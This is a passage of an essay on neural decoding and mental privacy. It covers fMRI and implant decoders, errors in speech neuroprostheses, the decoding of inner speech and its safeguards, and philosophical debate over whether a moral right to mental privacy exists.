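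Behaviour can even replace reports. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, and the viewer's experience alternates between the two although nothing on the screen changes. World Wide's *Binocular Rivalry* describes an experiment in which researchers inferred from a macaque's eye movements which picture it was consciously seeing, while recording from brain cells that respond to faces. Researchers could score a decoder against such eye movements without needing a report.

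But eye movements are not always a guide to what someone consciously sees. In a keynote talk summarised by the ASSC (2021), a society for the scientific study of consciousness, Marisa Carrasco described studies in which people's eye movements revealed visual processing that their reports did not. If someone says she can't see a face, but her eyes and a decoder both indicate one, both may be responding to processing she is unaware of. There is evidence for this worry in the macaque experiment, published as *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli*. A decoder that relied on those cells might correctly detect that the brain was processing a face and still be wrong about what the animal saw.

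Another way to train a decoder without reports is to use pictures that the experimenter has chosen. *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness* (Kolisnyk, Rankaduwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that such decoders have later recovered things people only imagined, and have produced outputs that match familiar visual illusions. In those cases the output matches what people see instead of what is on the screen, which is good evidence that the decoder tracks something about experience. But researchers know that people see the illusion largely because people say so, so reports still help to show that the decoder has succeeded, even though they weren't used to train it.

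### Photographs, hallucinations and heat

A picture decoder can correctly identify the photograph a person was shown and still be wrong about how it looked to her, so its record doesn't prove that it knows better than she does what she sees. Suppose an experimenter briefly shows a volunteer a photograph of a fox. She says she saw a dog, and the decoder chooses the fox. The experimenter can prove that she was wrong about the photograph. But the animal may well have looked like a dog to her, and if it did, her report of how it looked was correct, which is all that first-person authority covers.

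A hallucination can't be checked against a photograph. *Within-subject mental representations*, from the LilNCog laboratory in Lille, reports that real-time fMRI can now detect when a hallucination starts and stops, precisely enough for clinical use. The researchers hope to use such signals to train patients whose hallucinations have resisted treatment. If a patient said that a hallucination had stopped and the scan indicated that it hadn't, the researchers would face a version of de Vignemont's question. But the scan would show only when she was hallucinating, not what she was hallucinating, so it couldn't settle whether the elephant she saw was pink.

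Pain is an intermediate case. Mecacci and Haselager list it among the states that researchers have studied with functional brain recordings. An experimenter can set the temperature of a hot plate on a volunteer's arm, but not how much it hurts. Suppose a scan followed the temperature more closely than the volunteer's ratings did. Her ratings might have been careless. But the same temperature might also have hurt more on a day after she had slept badly, in which case her ratings would measure her pain better than the scan would.

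So nothing rules out premise 3, but the usual tests cannot establish it for pain or for unprompted thoughts. Establishing it in those cases would take several kinds of evidence that agree with one another and contradict the person, not just a high score for recognising photographs. Such evidence exists for patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see.

### Words the user did not mean

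Such conflicts have practical consequences for people who speak through a brain implant. Suppose a paralysed man's implant turns his attempts at speech into a synthetic voice. He tries to tell a nurse that he doesn't want the television, but the voice says, "I don't want the treatment." If the nurse takes the sentence as his, she will be wrong about what he wants. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) discusses such mistakes as a challenge to first-person authority.

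Some decoding errors come from other people's speech. The part of the brain that controls speech also responds to hearing it, so van Stuijvenberg and colleagues warn that an implant may decode something a visitor has said. Other errors come from the language model. Kolisnyk and colleagues describe a trial with a 50-word vocabulary in which the decoder alone got 60.5% of words wrong, and adding a language model reduced this to 25.6%. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, conclude that language models can bring the output closer to what users mean, so limiting their role would not necessarily give users more control. That is right on average, and newer implants make far fewer errors, but a language model also makes the remaining errors more fluent. A listener who heard "I don't want the tree mint" would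 ask what the user meant, but she would have no reason to question "I don't want the treatment".

The man may also have trouble correcting the mistake, because his denial must go through the same implant. If its language model favours "treatment" over "television", it may make the same error again, and the nurse will take the repetition as confirmation. This is another case of the independence problem. Sankaran and colleagues recommend giving users a separate, highly reliable signal, such as an attempted hand movement or an eye movement, to correct errors or to endorse a message when the stakes are high. The separate signal is valuable because it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the sentence.

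Even an accurate implant can produce words that its user rejects. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, give the examples of intrusive thoughts and words that someone is only practising. Suppose a man silently rehearses "I'm leaving you" to find out how saying it to his wife would feel, and the implant says it aloud. He can accept that the implant decoded the words correctly and still disown the sentence. His wife would be mistaken only if she concluded that he had told her he was leaving, or had decided to.

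In other cases there may be no fact about exactly what the user meant to say. Maslen and Rainey point out that people often start speaking with a "hazy intention". Someone may intend to agree with a friend without having chosen any words. If the implant produces "I couldn't agree more", he may be unable to say whether that overstates his agreement, since he had no finished sentence to compare it with.

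Maslen and Rainey therefore base ownership of a sentence on endorsement. The user owns it if, after reflecting on it and on the device's part in producing it, she would accept it as fitting her lasting values, desires and beliefs, or could give some other reason for standing by it. On this account she can own words that the language model largely supplied, just as a person can tell someone else "you took the words out of my mouth". Owning a sentence is also different from being responsible for it. If she knows her implant sometimes produces speech she didn't intend and leaves it on during a funeral, she may be to blame for the interruption but not for the words themselves.

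This is a sensible way to decide which words to treat as hers, but it doesn't show what she was thinking when the implant produced them. Hearing the words may even change what she thinks. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who accepts an inaccurate sentence, saying "now I think of it, I actually do stand by it!" Her endorsement makes the sentence hers from then on, but it is poor evidence that the decoder was right when it produced the sentence.

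Letting users approve each sentence before anyone hears it would prevent many of these problems, but it would slow conversation. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* notes that commands to start or stop the output introduce delays, and van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest letting users choose a slower, more controlled setting for decisions such as consent to a medical procedure. They also think listeners should leave room for corrections but stop questioning a statement once the user has confirmed it repeatedly. A nurse who asked the man for a sixth confirmation would be refusing to believe him rather than protecting him from his implant's errors.

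### Patients who cannot object

Kolisnyk and colleagues describe an imaginary patient, SK, who has no way to dispute a decoder's output. A car crash injured his brain fifteen years ago. He opens his eyes but doesn't follow instructions, so his doctors have diagnosed unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, also known as the vegetative state. Researchers show him photographs in an fMRI scanner, and a decoder produces recognisable pictures of his relatives' faces. His family take the pictures as proof that he can see them.

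His doctors are less sure, because a brain can process a face or a sentence without any conscious experience of it. Speech produces very similar brain activity in deeply anaesthetised people and awake people. Kolisnyk and colleagues also mention a patient diagnosed as being in a vegetative state whose brain responded specifically to faces, but whose reports after recovering suggest they hadn't consciously seen any. Here the brain recording and the person conflict, and Kolisnyk and colleagues give weight to the person's later report. The case isn't conclusive, though, because the patient might have consciously seen the faces and forgotten them.

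Theories of consciousness don't settle whether SK sees his family. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a visual signal becomes conscious only when the brain broadcasts it to frontal and parietal regions. Under recurrent processing theory, sustained activity in regions further back may be enough. Under one theory but not the other, the same scan could therefore count as evidence that he sees them.

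Much of what the pictures show may also come from the image generator. Kolisnyk and colleagues note that current systems cannot reconstruct the absence of experience, and some patients may have no experience. They recommend establishing that a patient is aware before interpreting any reconstruction. In one well-known study, researchers asked a patient diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through the rooms of a house. Each instruction produced its own pattern of brain activity, and neither pattern appeared at rest. Later patients used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes and no. By recent estimates, 15% to 25% of unresponsive patients show signs of awareness. A patient who fails the imagery test may still be conscious but unable to understand or remember the instruction.

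If a patient passes, the researchers should test the decoder. It should produce nothing when his eyes are closed and there is nothing to decode. If they show him a distorted face and the decoder outputs a normal one, the normal face probably came from the decoder's prior. They could also ask him to imagine walking through his home and compare the output with photographs of it. He should have some way to accept or reject their interpretation, perhaps by briefly imagining something as a signal.

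Kolisnyk and colleagues also propose that researchers give up on reconstruction if the patient's ability to follow instructions doesn't reappear from one session to the next, if the decoder's performance collapses when they weaken the prior, or if the decoder produces plausible pictures when there is nothing to decode.

Strictly applied, these rules would prevent anyone from treating SK's pictures as a record of his experience, which would be hard on his family. That would still be the right result, because his failure to object is not evidence that he agrees. The rules also mean that reconstruction is most trustworthy for patients who can already answer questions another way. If such a patient rejected a picture, the doctors should ask again on another day, since the yes-or-no signal can fail too. But the patient produces that signal to answer them, so a consistent "no" should count for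 much more than a realistic picture.

### The harm of being disbelieved

Suppose the decoder prints "I'm happy to move to Leeds", but the woman in the scanner has had no such thought. She tells her husband that she doesn't want to go. He believes the printout, decides that she is only nervous, and signs the lease. He has wronged her by disregarding her sincere word about what she wants in a decision about her own life. This is wrong even though the decoder revealed no secret, since the printout is false and she told him the truth herself.

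She would also find it hard to win the argument. An eyewitness whom nobody believes can look for a second witness or a photograph. The woman knows what she wants without evidence, so when her husband refuses to take her word for it, she may have nothing else to offer. If he thinks she is deceiving herself, he may take her protests as further evidence of it. She might eventually wonder whether he is right.

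Rainey and colleagues suggest that devices that appear to read minds could undermine a person's standing as an agent, whether or not they really read minds. Even an inaccurate decoder can do this if people trust it. Yet listening to a decoder isn't always disrespectful. A wife who tells her husband that he seems angry does him no wrong if she has good evidence and is willing to hear his answer, and the same conditions apply to using a decoder.

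*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* draws on Isaiah Berlin to describe a political version of the danger. Someone who believes that a person has a hidden "true self" can overrule everything she says while claiming to give her what she really wants. The paper adds that a preferred pattern of brain activity could be used in the same way. A hospital might treat a patient's refusal of surgery as superficial because a scan seemed to show a deeper wish to have it. But the patient may have felt that wish and rejected it, so detecting it would not show that she had consented.

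Disbelieving someone who reports pain can harm them physically. Suppose a patient says she is in pain and the 99.5% scan indicates that she isn't. On the original assumptions, there is about a 20% chance that she is right. But if leaving her in pain would be nine times as bad as giving her a painkiller she doesn't need, her doctor should treat her whenever the chance of pain is above 10%. So he has good reason to give her the painkiller even if he thinks she is probably mistaken.

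## Control over disclosure when people cooperate, resist or do not know

A patient who knows she has been scanned can dispute the result and refuse another scan, but someone unaware that a decoder is running can do neither. So how much control people keep over their thoughts depends partly on how well decoders work on those who resist or don't know they are being decoded, and not only on volunteers.

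### Five ways to judge a method

Mecacci and Haselager propose five criteria for judging a brain-reading method. Accuracy is how often it identifies a mental state correctly. Reliability is how consistent its results are over time and between people. Informativity is how relevant the results are to what the user wants to know. Concealability concerns secret readings, and enforceability concerns forced ones.

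A method can be accurate and reliable without being informative. Mecacci and Haselager give the example of a study that mapped how the brain represents 12 broad categories of meaning. A decoder based on it might detect that a man was thinking about a person, but not which person. If his wife suspected him of having an affair, she would learn almost nothing from this.

Whether a person can keep a thought to herself depends most on a decoder's concealability and enforceability, because these affect who controls disclosure. Accuracy, reliability and informativity describe only how much the decoder can find out. A machine might transcribe thoughts perfectly, but only while the wearer holds down a button, so she would still control what she discloses. A cruder machine, hidden in an office ceiling, might detect only whether employees are bored, but it would take some control away from them because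 they could no longer feign interest in a meeting.

The criteria affect one another. A method that isn't reliable across people has to be trained on each new person, so anyone who refuses to take part in the training is safe from it. Making a decoder more reliable across people would remove this protection, even if nobody intended to make it easier to use by force.

Someone can also record a person's brain activity openly but conceal what the recording is for. In 2017, Mecacci and Haselager pointed to cheap EEG headsets, sold as hands-free game controllers, which they said could already collect personal information without the wearer's knowledge. They did not suggest that a headset could transcribe thoughts, and even 49 hours of EEG from the Sherlock Holmes reader did not produce a decoder that could. But the wearer of a gaming headset has agreed only to play a game, and she can't tell what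 else the company is inferring from the signal.

It is harder to read someone's brain against her will if she knows about it. Mecacci and Haselager explain that she can produce enough noise to ruin a scan by moving her muscles, though researchers would probably notice. They would find it harder to tell if she let her mind wander or did the task only some of the time. This matters because visible resistance itself reveals something. For example, a guest who disliked a dinner can hide her opinion by praising it, but only if the host doesn't realise she is hiding it. If she refused to answer, he could guess that she disliked the dinner.

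### The 2023 decoder

Much of the public reassurance about resistance goes back to the fMRI language decoder that Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin described in *Nature Neuroscience* in May 2023. NIH reports that three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner, and that the researchers built a separate decoder for each person. When the volunteers then listened to new stories, the decoder's text closely matched the meaning of the original about half the time, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023). For example, when a speaker said they didn't have a driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." This roughly preserves the meaning but changes "I" to "she", which would be a serious mistake if anyone were using the decoder to find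 out who had done what.

Besides picking out which story a person was imagining, the decoder accurately described some events in four short silent films volunteers watched. By most measures, it performed much better than chance with recordings from any one of three brain regions alone.

The researchers tested privacy in two ways. They tried decoders on people who had not supplied the training data, and the results were unintelligible. According to the study, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, such decoders "performed barely above chance". They also asked the volunteers to resist decoding by naming and imagining animals or telling themselves a different story while a story was playing. When the volunteers did this, the decoder could no longer reproduce the story they were hearing.

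In *A 'brain decoder' can read minds. But how good is it?*, Ramakrishnan (2023) reports that an outside neuroscientist, Edmund Lalor, considered the threat to privacy minimal and thought that quickly reading people's minds without their knowledge was still very far off.

The resistance test is good evidence that people can stop this decoder from following a story played to them, but weaker evidence that they could hide a thought of their own. Since the decoder works to some degree on imagined stories, it might pick up parts of the story a volunteer tells herself to resist it. To hide a thought in this way, she has to avoid having it while the scanner is running. That may be possible for a few minutes if nobody mentions the subject. But if her husband asked whether she wanted to move to Leeds, she might answer silently before she could start listing animals. The volunteers were not trying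 to conceal the answer to a question.

The participants also knew when to resist. Someone who cooperates at first and later changes her mind can spoil later scans, but she can do nothing about the recordings the researchers already have.

### Learning from other people's brains

Although decoders trained on one person had failed on others, Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, soon found a way to transfer a decoder to a person who had supplied little data. Suppose a decoder has been trained on Ben's brain activity during ten hours of listening to stories in the scanner, and the researchers now want to use it on Ann. They play both people the same short set of stories or silent films. Because Ann and Ben have seen or heard the same thing, a computer can learn to predict the activity at each point in Ben's brain from the activity in Ann's.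 When Ann hears something new, the computer converts her recording into the one Ben would probably have produced, and Ben's decoder turns it into words.

Tang and Huth tested this on three people, treating each in turn as the newcomer and combining the predictions of decoders trained on the other two. They scored the output by its similarity in meaning to the story the newcomer was hearing. A decoder trained on ten hours of the newcomer's own data scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. The transferred decoders scored 9.2 with only 70 minutes of data collected while the newcomer listened to stories, and 8.3 with the same amount collected during silent films. They also beat decoders trained from scratch on the same amount of data.

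The group later published the method in *Current Biology*. Airhart (2025) says in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* that training takes about an hour of watching short silent videos, such as Pixar films, instead of 16 hours of listening to podcasts. The method is meant to help people with aphasia, who may be unable to follow the stories used in the original training.

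The same feature makes the method easier to misuse. A person who agrees to watch cartoons in a scanner has no obvious reason to think she is helping anyone decode language from her brain. Tang and Huth themselves warn that using one kind of material to match brains and another to train decoders can obscure what a person's data will reveal, and they call for new rights and regulations.

The early reassurance therefore holds only in part. Airhart reports that the new version of the decoder still requires willing participants and that they can still make its output unusable by thinking about other things. But people no longer need to spend many hours training the decoder before it works on them. They now lie still and watch films for an hour, and someone could do that willingly without understanding that it would let the decoder work on her.

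Other research suggests that decoders will need still less from each new person. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, used a similar method to predict how a new person's brain would respond to stories, and the predictions improved as they added more reference participants and more data from each. They mapped the brain rather than decoding text. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, analysed fMRI from 227 people who listened to Chinese, English or French. Decoders trained on speakers of one language did better than a baseline without brain data when other people listened to another language. Decoders trained on the Chinese data also helped to identify which of 12 passages a separate group of French speakers were hearing. This was only a choice from a list, but it shows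 that decoders can be of some use on brains they were not trained on.

Researchers disagree about how well a decoder can reconstruct the pictures a person is looking at without training data from that person. *ZEBRA* (2025) describes a system that does this and calls its reconstructions accurate. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) says the problem "remains largely unsolved", and cites a study of 177 people in which performance on new people depended strongly on how many others had supplied training data. If that pattern continues, refusing to train a decoder will protect a person less as more people supply training data. She would still have to be in a scanner, and nobody can put her in one secretly while she is awake.

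### Inner speech in the motor cortex

A user carries her implant everywhere, so it could pick up her silent remarks all day. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, published in *Cell* in August 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues asked whether implants designed to decode attempted speech could also decode inner speech. They studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had severely impaired speech. The fourth, a man with motor neurone disease, depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

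The participants tried to say seven short words, said them inwardly, heard them or read them silently. Each activity produced recognisable patterns in parts of the motor cortex. For one woman, the decoder identified 72.6% of words said inwardly and 97.9% of words she tried to say, compared with 14.3% expected by chance. Saying a word inwardly produced a weaker version of the pattern for trying to say it.

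Three participants then used a decoder that turned inner speech into text in real time. They saw sentences on a screen and said each one silently at their own pace. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. Two of the three also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%. The tests were small, with 15 to 29 sentences each, but the results are good for a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

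The participants wanted the decoder to read those sentences. To find out what it might decode when they did not intend it to, Kunz and colleagues gave them tasks that people often do by talking to themselves. One woman saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them before moving a joystick in those directions. Although nobody told her to use words, the researchers could decode the direction at each of the three positions better than chance while she waited to move.

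Inner speech is the best explanation for these results. Her plan to move her hand does not seem to account for them, because the researchers could not decode the direction of a single arrow she had to remember, although the hand movement was the same. Nor could they decode the directions when she memorised a drawing made of three lines, which she probably pictured instead of describing. Decoding improved when they told her to remember the arrows in words instead of visually. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect.

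In another task, two participants looked at a grid of coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 shapes of one kind. The researchers limited the decoder's output to the numbers from one to twenty and had it decode each number independently, so it had no built-in tendency to count upwards. The decoded numbers still rose by an average of 0.48 per step for one participant and 0.33 for the other, compared with 1 for perfect decoding of someone counting in ones. The output therefore showed that the participants were counting, but the numbers were often wrong.

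With an ordinary language model instead, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 numbers for one participant and 2.0 for the other, though each was counting at least ten shapes. It still produced more numbers than when they were silently saying ordinary sentences.

Free thought was much harder to decode. The researchers gave participants prompts such as thinking of a favourite quotation from a film, and sometimes asked them to clear their minds for comparison. For one man, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words after the verbal prompts and 5.8 when he tried to clear his mind. This suggests that it was responding to something in his thoughts, but the output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the output, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it represented what anyone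 had been thinking. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) also says that current technology can't read complete thoughts in a stable way.

Another result is more troubling for people who already have speech implants. Kunz and colleagues trained decoders only on sentences that three participants had tried to say, then tested them on sentences the same people said silently. All three decoders did better than chance, which means their output was related to the silent sentences but not necessarily understandable. For one participant, the decoder produced far too many words, many of them duplicates. Even so, users can't assume that an implant won't pick up inner speech just because it was trained only on attempted speech.

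### Telling trying from imagining

Kunz and colleagues found that attempted and inner speech differ not only in strength but also along what they call the motor-intent dimension. If they differed only in strength, a decoder might confuse inner speech with a weak attempt to speak.

Suppose researchers record from two electrodes while a man says "yes" and "no". When he says the words inwardly, the readings are (4, 5) for "yes" and (6, 5) for "no". When he tries to say them aloud, they are (3, 9) and (7, 9). The first electrode's reading depends on the word, and the gap between the words grows from 2 to 4 when he tries to speak. The second electrode's reading is the same for both words but rises from 5 to 9 when he tries to speak, so it shows whether he is trying.

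In the experiment, the equivalent of the second electrode was a direction through 128 measurements. To find it, the researchers averaged the readings for all the attempted words and for all the imagined words, then took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / |c_attempted − c_inner|

Here c_attempted and c_inner are the two averages, and dividing by the distance between them gives v a length of one. For the man in the example, the averages are (5, 9) and (5, 5), so v is (0, 1).

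Signals from implanted electrodes drift during a session, so drift alone could produce a difference between attempted and imagined words recorded at different times. Kunz and colleagues mixed the two kinds of trial at random to rule this out. The difference between attempted and imagined speech was at least about as large as the differences between words. It was present even in the man who could move only his eyes, so it reflects the effort to speak rather than any movement of the mouth.

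They also removed the motor-intent signal from the data to see what it contributed. In the example, this would set the second electrode's reading to zero, leaving 3 and 7 for the attempted words and 4 and 6 for the imagined ones. A decoder could still recognise "yes" and "no" but would have more trouble telling whether he had tried to say them. In the real data, the decoders recognised words about as well as before but became significantly worse at telling attempted speech from inner speech.

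### Two safeguards

Kunz and colleagues used this difference to make an attempted-speech decoder ignore inner speech. Such decoders normally learn only from sentences that people try to say. The researchers added sentences that participants had said silently, and labelled them as silence. The retrained decoder was still about as good at decoding attempted speech, and it rarely produced anything when the person was only imagining a sentence. However, they tested it only on stored recordings, and the inner speech consisted of sentences the researchers had supplied. The tests therefore do not show whether the decoder also ignores a user's daydreaming or spontaneous inner speech.

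This method can't help someone who uses inner speech to communicate, since it would block everything she wanted to say, so the researchers tried a password for inner-speech decoders. The software displayed nothing unless the user first silently said "chittychittybangbang", a phrase the researchers chose because it is distinctive and rarely comes up by accident. One woman completed 80 trials, half with the phrase and half without, and the system responded correctly in 79 of them (98.75%). When unlocked, it still got about 43% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary.

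One mistake in 80 trials is impressive, but only 40 of the trials tested whether the decoder would stay locked. That is too few to rule out the decoder unlocking by mistake once in every 50 sentences. At that rate, someone who said 500 sentences to herself in a day would unlock it about ten times.

Both safeguards also depend on whoever controls the software. The decoder has to process everything the woman says to herself to detect the password, and the program then withholds whatever comes before the password. Someone with access to the program could switch that rule off. An engineer who had labelled silent sentences as silence could also relabel the same recordings with their words. The safeguards are well suited to preventing an implant from accidentally voicing a private remark, but they would not stop a company or government that wanted to listen. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026),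 a review of speech implants, recommends that users be able to give separate permissions for attempted and inner speech, and that manufacturers limit how much neural data they collect and keep.

*BrainWhisperer* (2026), which describes a decoder for implants, says that decoding requires the user's cooperation and that counting silently or keeping up an inner monologue can disrupt it. Counting might well garble a sentence that the user is trying to hide, but the experiment with the coloured shapes shows that silent counting can itself produce decodable activity in the motor cortex.

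### Movement and meaning

In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) suggest that the danger depends on which stage of speech a decoder reads. On their account, a thought begins as activity in a widely distributed brain network that represents concepts. Later stages turn it into words and sounds, and finally the motor cortex sends instructions to the lips, tongue and larynx. A bilingual speaker of English and Chinese has much the same concept of a woman in both languages, but needs different motor instructions to say each word.

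Sankaran and Chiong argue that movement signals usually indicate that a person means to speak. Some of the neurons involved are only two connections from the muscles of the vocal tract, and most studies have found that they respond weakly unless the person deliberately tries to speak. Meaning signals do not indicate an intention to speak, because they are also active when someone watches a film, listens to a friend or thinks privately. A decoder trained on what a person wants to say might therefore also decode things she does not want to say.

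The Austin decoder supports what they say about meaning. It was trained on brain responses to stories and then described silent films, which people watch without intending to say anything. Huth told Airhart that what it decodes "isn't actually language" but something above the level of language. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* describes decoders that were trained on pictures and captions and then worked on scenes that people only imagined. Meaning signals may also transfer better between people. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the brain's organisation of meaning was more alike across languages in areas that combine many kinds of information than in areas that deal with sensation and movement. If meaning signals do transfer better, other people's data can help most in decoding the signals that are least informative about whether a person intends to speak.

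The implant study gives less support to the claim about movement. Imagined words produced weaker activity in the motor cortex than attempted ones, as Sankaran and Chiong would expect, but decoders could still turn it into sentences. Hearing a word could produce even clearer activity than trying to say it. In one woman, the decoder identified 92.1% of the words she heard and 80.0% of those she tried to say aloud. People don't intend to say a word merely because they hear it, so decoding words from the motor cortex doesn't show that the user wanted to speak.

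Sankaran and Chiong acknowledge that a recent study of inner speech complicates their picture, and their argument doesn't depend only on which part of the brain is involved. They also want journalists to ask whether researchers took a decoder trained on deliberate communication and tested it on signals the person didn't mean to communicate. This is a better question than which part of the brain is involved. Kunz and colleagues ran such a test, and the attempted-speech decoders responded to inner speech.

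The motor-intent signal can help distinguish attempted speech from inner speech, even though the same electrodes pick up both. But someone can try to speak without meaning to communicate. A paralysed man practising a wedding speech alone in his room may try to say every word without wanting anyone to hear it. If his implant sent the words to a loudspeaker in the kitchen, he would lose his choice of audience even though the implant had correctly detected his attempt to speak.

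Someone who uses an inner-speech implant intends to communicate but doesn't try to move her mouth. The three people who used one in real time preferred this to trying to speak, because it took less effort and didn't change how they looked to others. If other users agree, implants may come to rely on signals that lack the motor sign of an intention to speak, and users will need a switch, such as a password, instead.

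Sankaran and Chiong don't want to ban meaning decoders, because some people have no good alternative. A stroke can damage the motor cortex so badly that it no longer produces usable speech signals, and people with some kinds of aphasia can't find the words they would try to say. These people would depend on a meaning decoder, which uses signals that don't show when they mean to speak. A silent password may not help someone who has trouble producing words, so they would need another way to switch the decoder on and off, such as an eye movement.

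## Whether there is a moral right to mental privacy

A switch on an implant protects its user only as long as the people who control the software respect her setting. Most people would say that she is owed this even if no law requires it, because she has a right to keep her thoughts to herself. But it is hard to say what such a right forbids.

### Ryberg's challenge

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg explains the difficulty in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading, and Mental Privacy*. He takes a moral right to mental privacy to be a protective zone around a person's mental life, which others must not enter against her will without a strong justification. Everyday mind reading seems to enter this zone constantly. Suppose a man sees a woman eat a biscuit, and a minute later hears her tell someone that she hasn't had one. He knows that she is lying, and she would rather he didn't, but he has done her no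 wrong. The argument goes:

1. People infer one another's thoughts and feelings all day from faces, words and behaviour, often without permission.
2. This everyday mind reading does not violate a right to mental privacy.
3. If reading someone's brain against her will does violate such a right, it must differ from everyday mind reading in a way that matters morally and has to do with privacy.
4. None of the differences that people have proposed is satisfactory.

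Therefore nobody has yet explained how brain reading violates a right to mental privacy.

Ryberg claims only that, if brain reading is wrong, nobody has shown that it is wrong because it violates a right to mental privacy. He does not conclude that brain reading is harmless. He accepts that people often have a strong interest in hiding what they think, and that forcing someone into a scanner might violate her right over her own body. He also admits that a better account of the right to mental privacy might exist, and asks any reader who has one to publish it.

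### The proposed differences

Lack of consent doesn't distinguish reading a person's brain by force from the case of the woman with the biscuit, because she didn't consent either. Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise violate a right, as an invitation turns a trespasser into a guest, but it can't explain why the right exists. Nobody needs an invitation to walk across a public square, because nobody has a right to keep others out of it.

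Brain reading might also be worse because it exposes what a person has chosen not to show. A decoder might detect a dinner guest's disgust even while she praises the food. Ryberg answers that ordinary observers also detect what people are trying to hide, as when someone blushes. If it were always wrong to learn what someone has chosen to hide, a host would wrong his guest by noticing that she had barely eaten.

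Perhaps what matters is whether she can defend herself. People can usually control their expressions in company, but a brain recording seems to bypass that control. Ryberg compares this with Andrew von Hirsch's objection to security cameras, that people can adjust their behaviour to a passer-by but not to an observer they can't see. But he points out that people can defend themselves against brain reading, such as by moving in the scanner or choosing what to think about. A bus passenger who doesn't realise that someone is watching her, however, has little defence against everyday mind reading.

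Ryberg overestimates the defences against brain reading. They are of little use once another person has raised the subject, and of no use if the scan is secret. He mentions secret brain reading, the kind people fear most, but doesn't discuss it in detail. The bus passenger is still a problem for this proposal. She is about as defenceless as the victim of a secret scan, yet hardly anyone would say that the person across the aisle violated her rights by noticing that she looked sad.

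Another possible difference is depth, since a decoder might reveal far more than a face does. Ryberg replies that everyday mind reading already reveals thoughts, intentions, moods and emotions, so no special type of information is available only from the brain. If the difference is one of amount, anyone who relies on it has to say how much is too much. He thinks it would be arbitrary to allow two minutes of mind reading and forbid two and a half.

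This last point is weak, because many moral distinctions have no exact boundary. Nobody can say how many unwanted phone calls amount to harassment, but one call doesn't and two hundred do. A better objection to the proposal is that how someone comes to know another person's thoughts matters more than how much he knows. A man who has been married for forty years may know a lot about his wife's thoughts without having violated her privacy.

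Ryberg also considers whether brain reading is more direct or more reliable than ordinary inference. It is indirect, because getting from a scan to a person's thoughts takes a long series of technical and theoretical steps. Reliability seems more promising, since someone who looks at a colleague's bank statement learns her salary far more reliably than someone who guesses it from her clothes. But fMRI lie detectors make many mistakes, while the man who saw the biscuit disappear is almost certainly right, so by this test his inference would be a worse violation than the scan.

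### Replies to Ryberg

*Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy*, published in 2024, criticises several forms of scepticism about threats to mental privacy. One of its replies to Ryberg's argument is that a practice can be widespread and still be wrong, as murder is. This misses the point, because Ryberg relies on the judgement that everyday mind reading is innocent, not on how common it is. Almost everyone shares that judgement, while nobody thinks murder is innocent.

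A better reply in the same paper is that people need everyday mind reading to deal with one another and can't really control it, whereas they can choose whether to use a brain scanner. There could hardly be a duty not to notice that a friend is upset, since nobody could fulfil it. But some everyday mind reading is deliberate. A detective may study a suspect's face for signs of fear when he could easily look away. He doesn't seem to violate the suspect's mental privacy, so the difference between everyday mind reading and brain scanning must involve more than whether people can control it.

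The paper also raises the possibility that everyday categories such as belief and desire don't correspond to anything real. If so, only a decoder based on a better theory of the brain could read what is actually in a mind. This would distinguish the two kinds of mind reading, but it is an odd basis for a right. The woman in the scanner objects to her husband knowing that she doesn't want to move to Leeds, and not wanting to move is something those everyday categories describe.

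Rejecting premise 2 is more promising, because some everyday mind reading does violate privacy. Suppose a man stands in his neighbour's garden at night and watches her face through a gap in the curtains as she reads a letter. He wrongs her, even though he uses no technology and learns only what he could have learned by sitting opposite her on a bus. Ryberg accepts that natural mind reading can be morally wrong, but not that this helps to define the right to mental privacy.

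It may help more than he allows. The person on the bus draws a conclusion from a face that is on view, while the man in the garden obtains evidence that his neighbour has kept out of sight. On this account, people may interpret what others show them, even unwillingly, as with a blush, but they may not take evidence from a place where they are not entitled to look. A person's brain activity is normally such a place. This distinction also separates the bus from the garden, so it does more than restate the difference between brains and behaviour that needs explaining.

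Ryberg could reply that the man's wrong was spying on a house, and that the wrong in brain reading is interfering with a body. But suppose a hospital records a woman's brain activity to treat her epilepsy, and a technician later runs the stored recording through a language decoder out of curiosity. He hasn't touched her. He may have broken the hospital's rules, but that doesn't seem to be her whole complaint. A stranger who reads a diary he finds on a train has broken no promise and entered nobody's house, but he has read something he should have left alone.

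This answer presupposes that people already know where others are entitled to look, so it only extends an ordinary right to privacy to thoughts instead of establishing a special right from scratch. It also leaves hard cases. For example, a woman might make a video of herself public without knowing that software could detect her mood from facial movements that no human observer could notice. Unclear boundaries don't mean that there is no right, however, and secretly decoding someone's silent speech would clearly violate it.

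### Intimacy between transparent people

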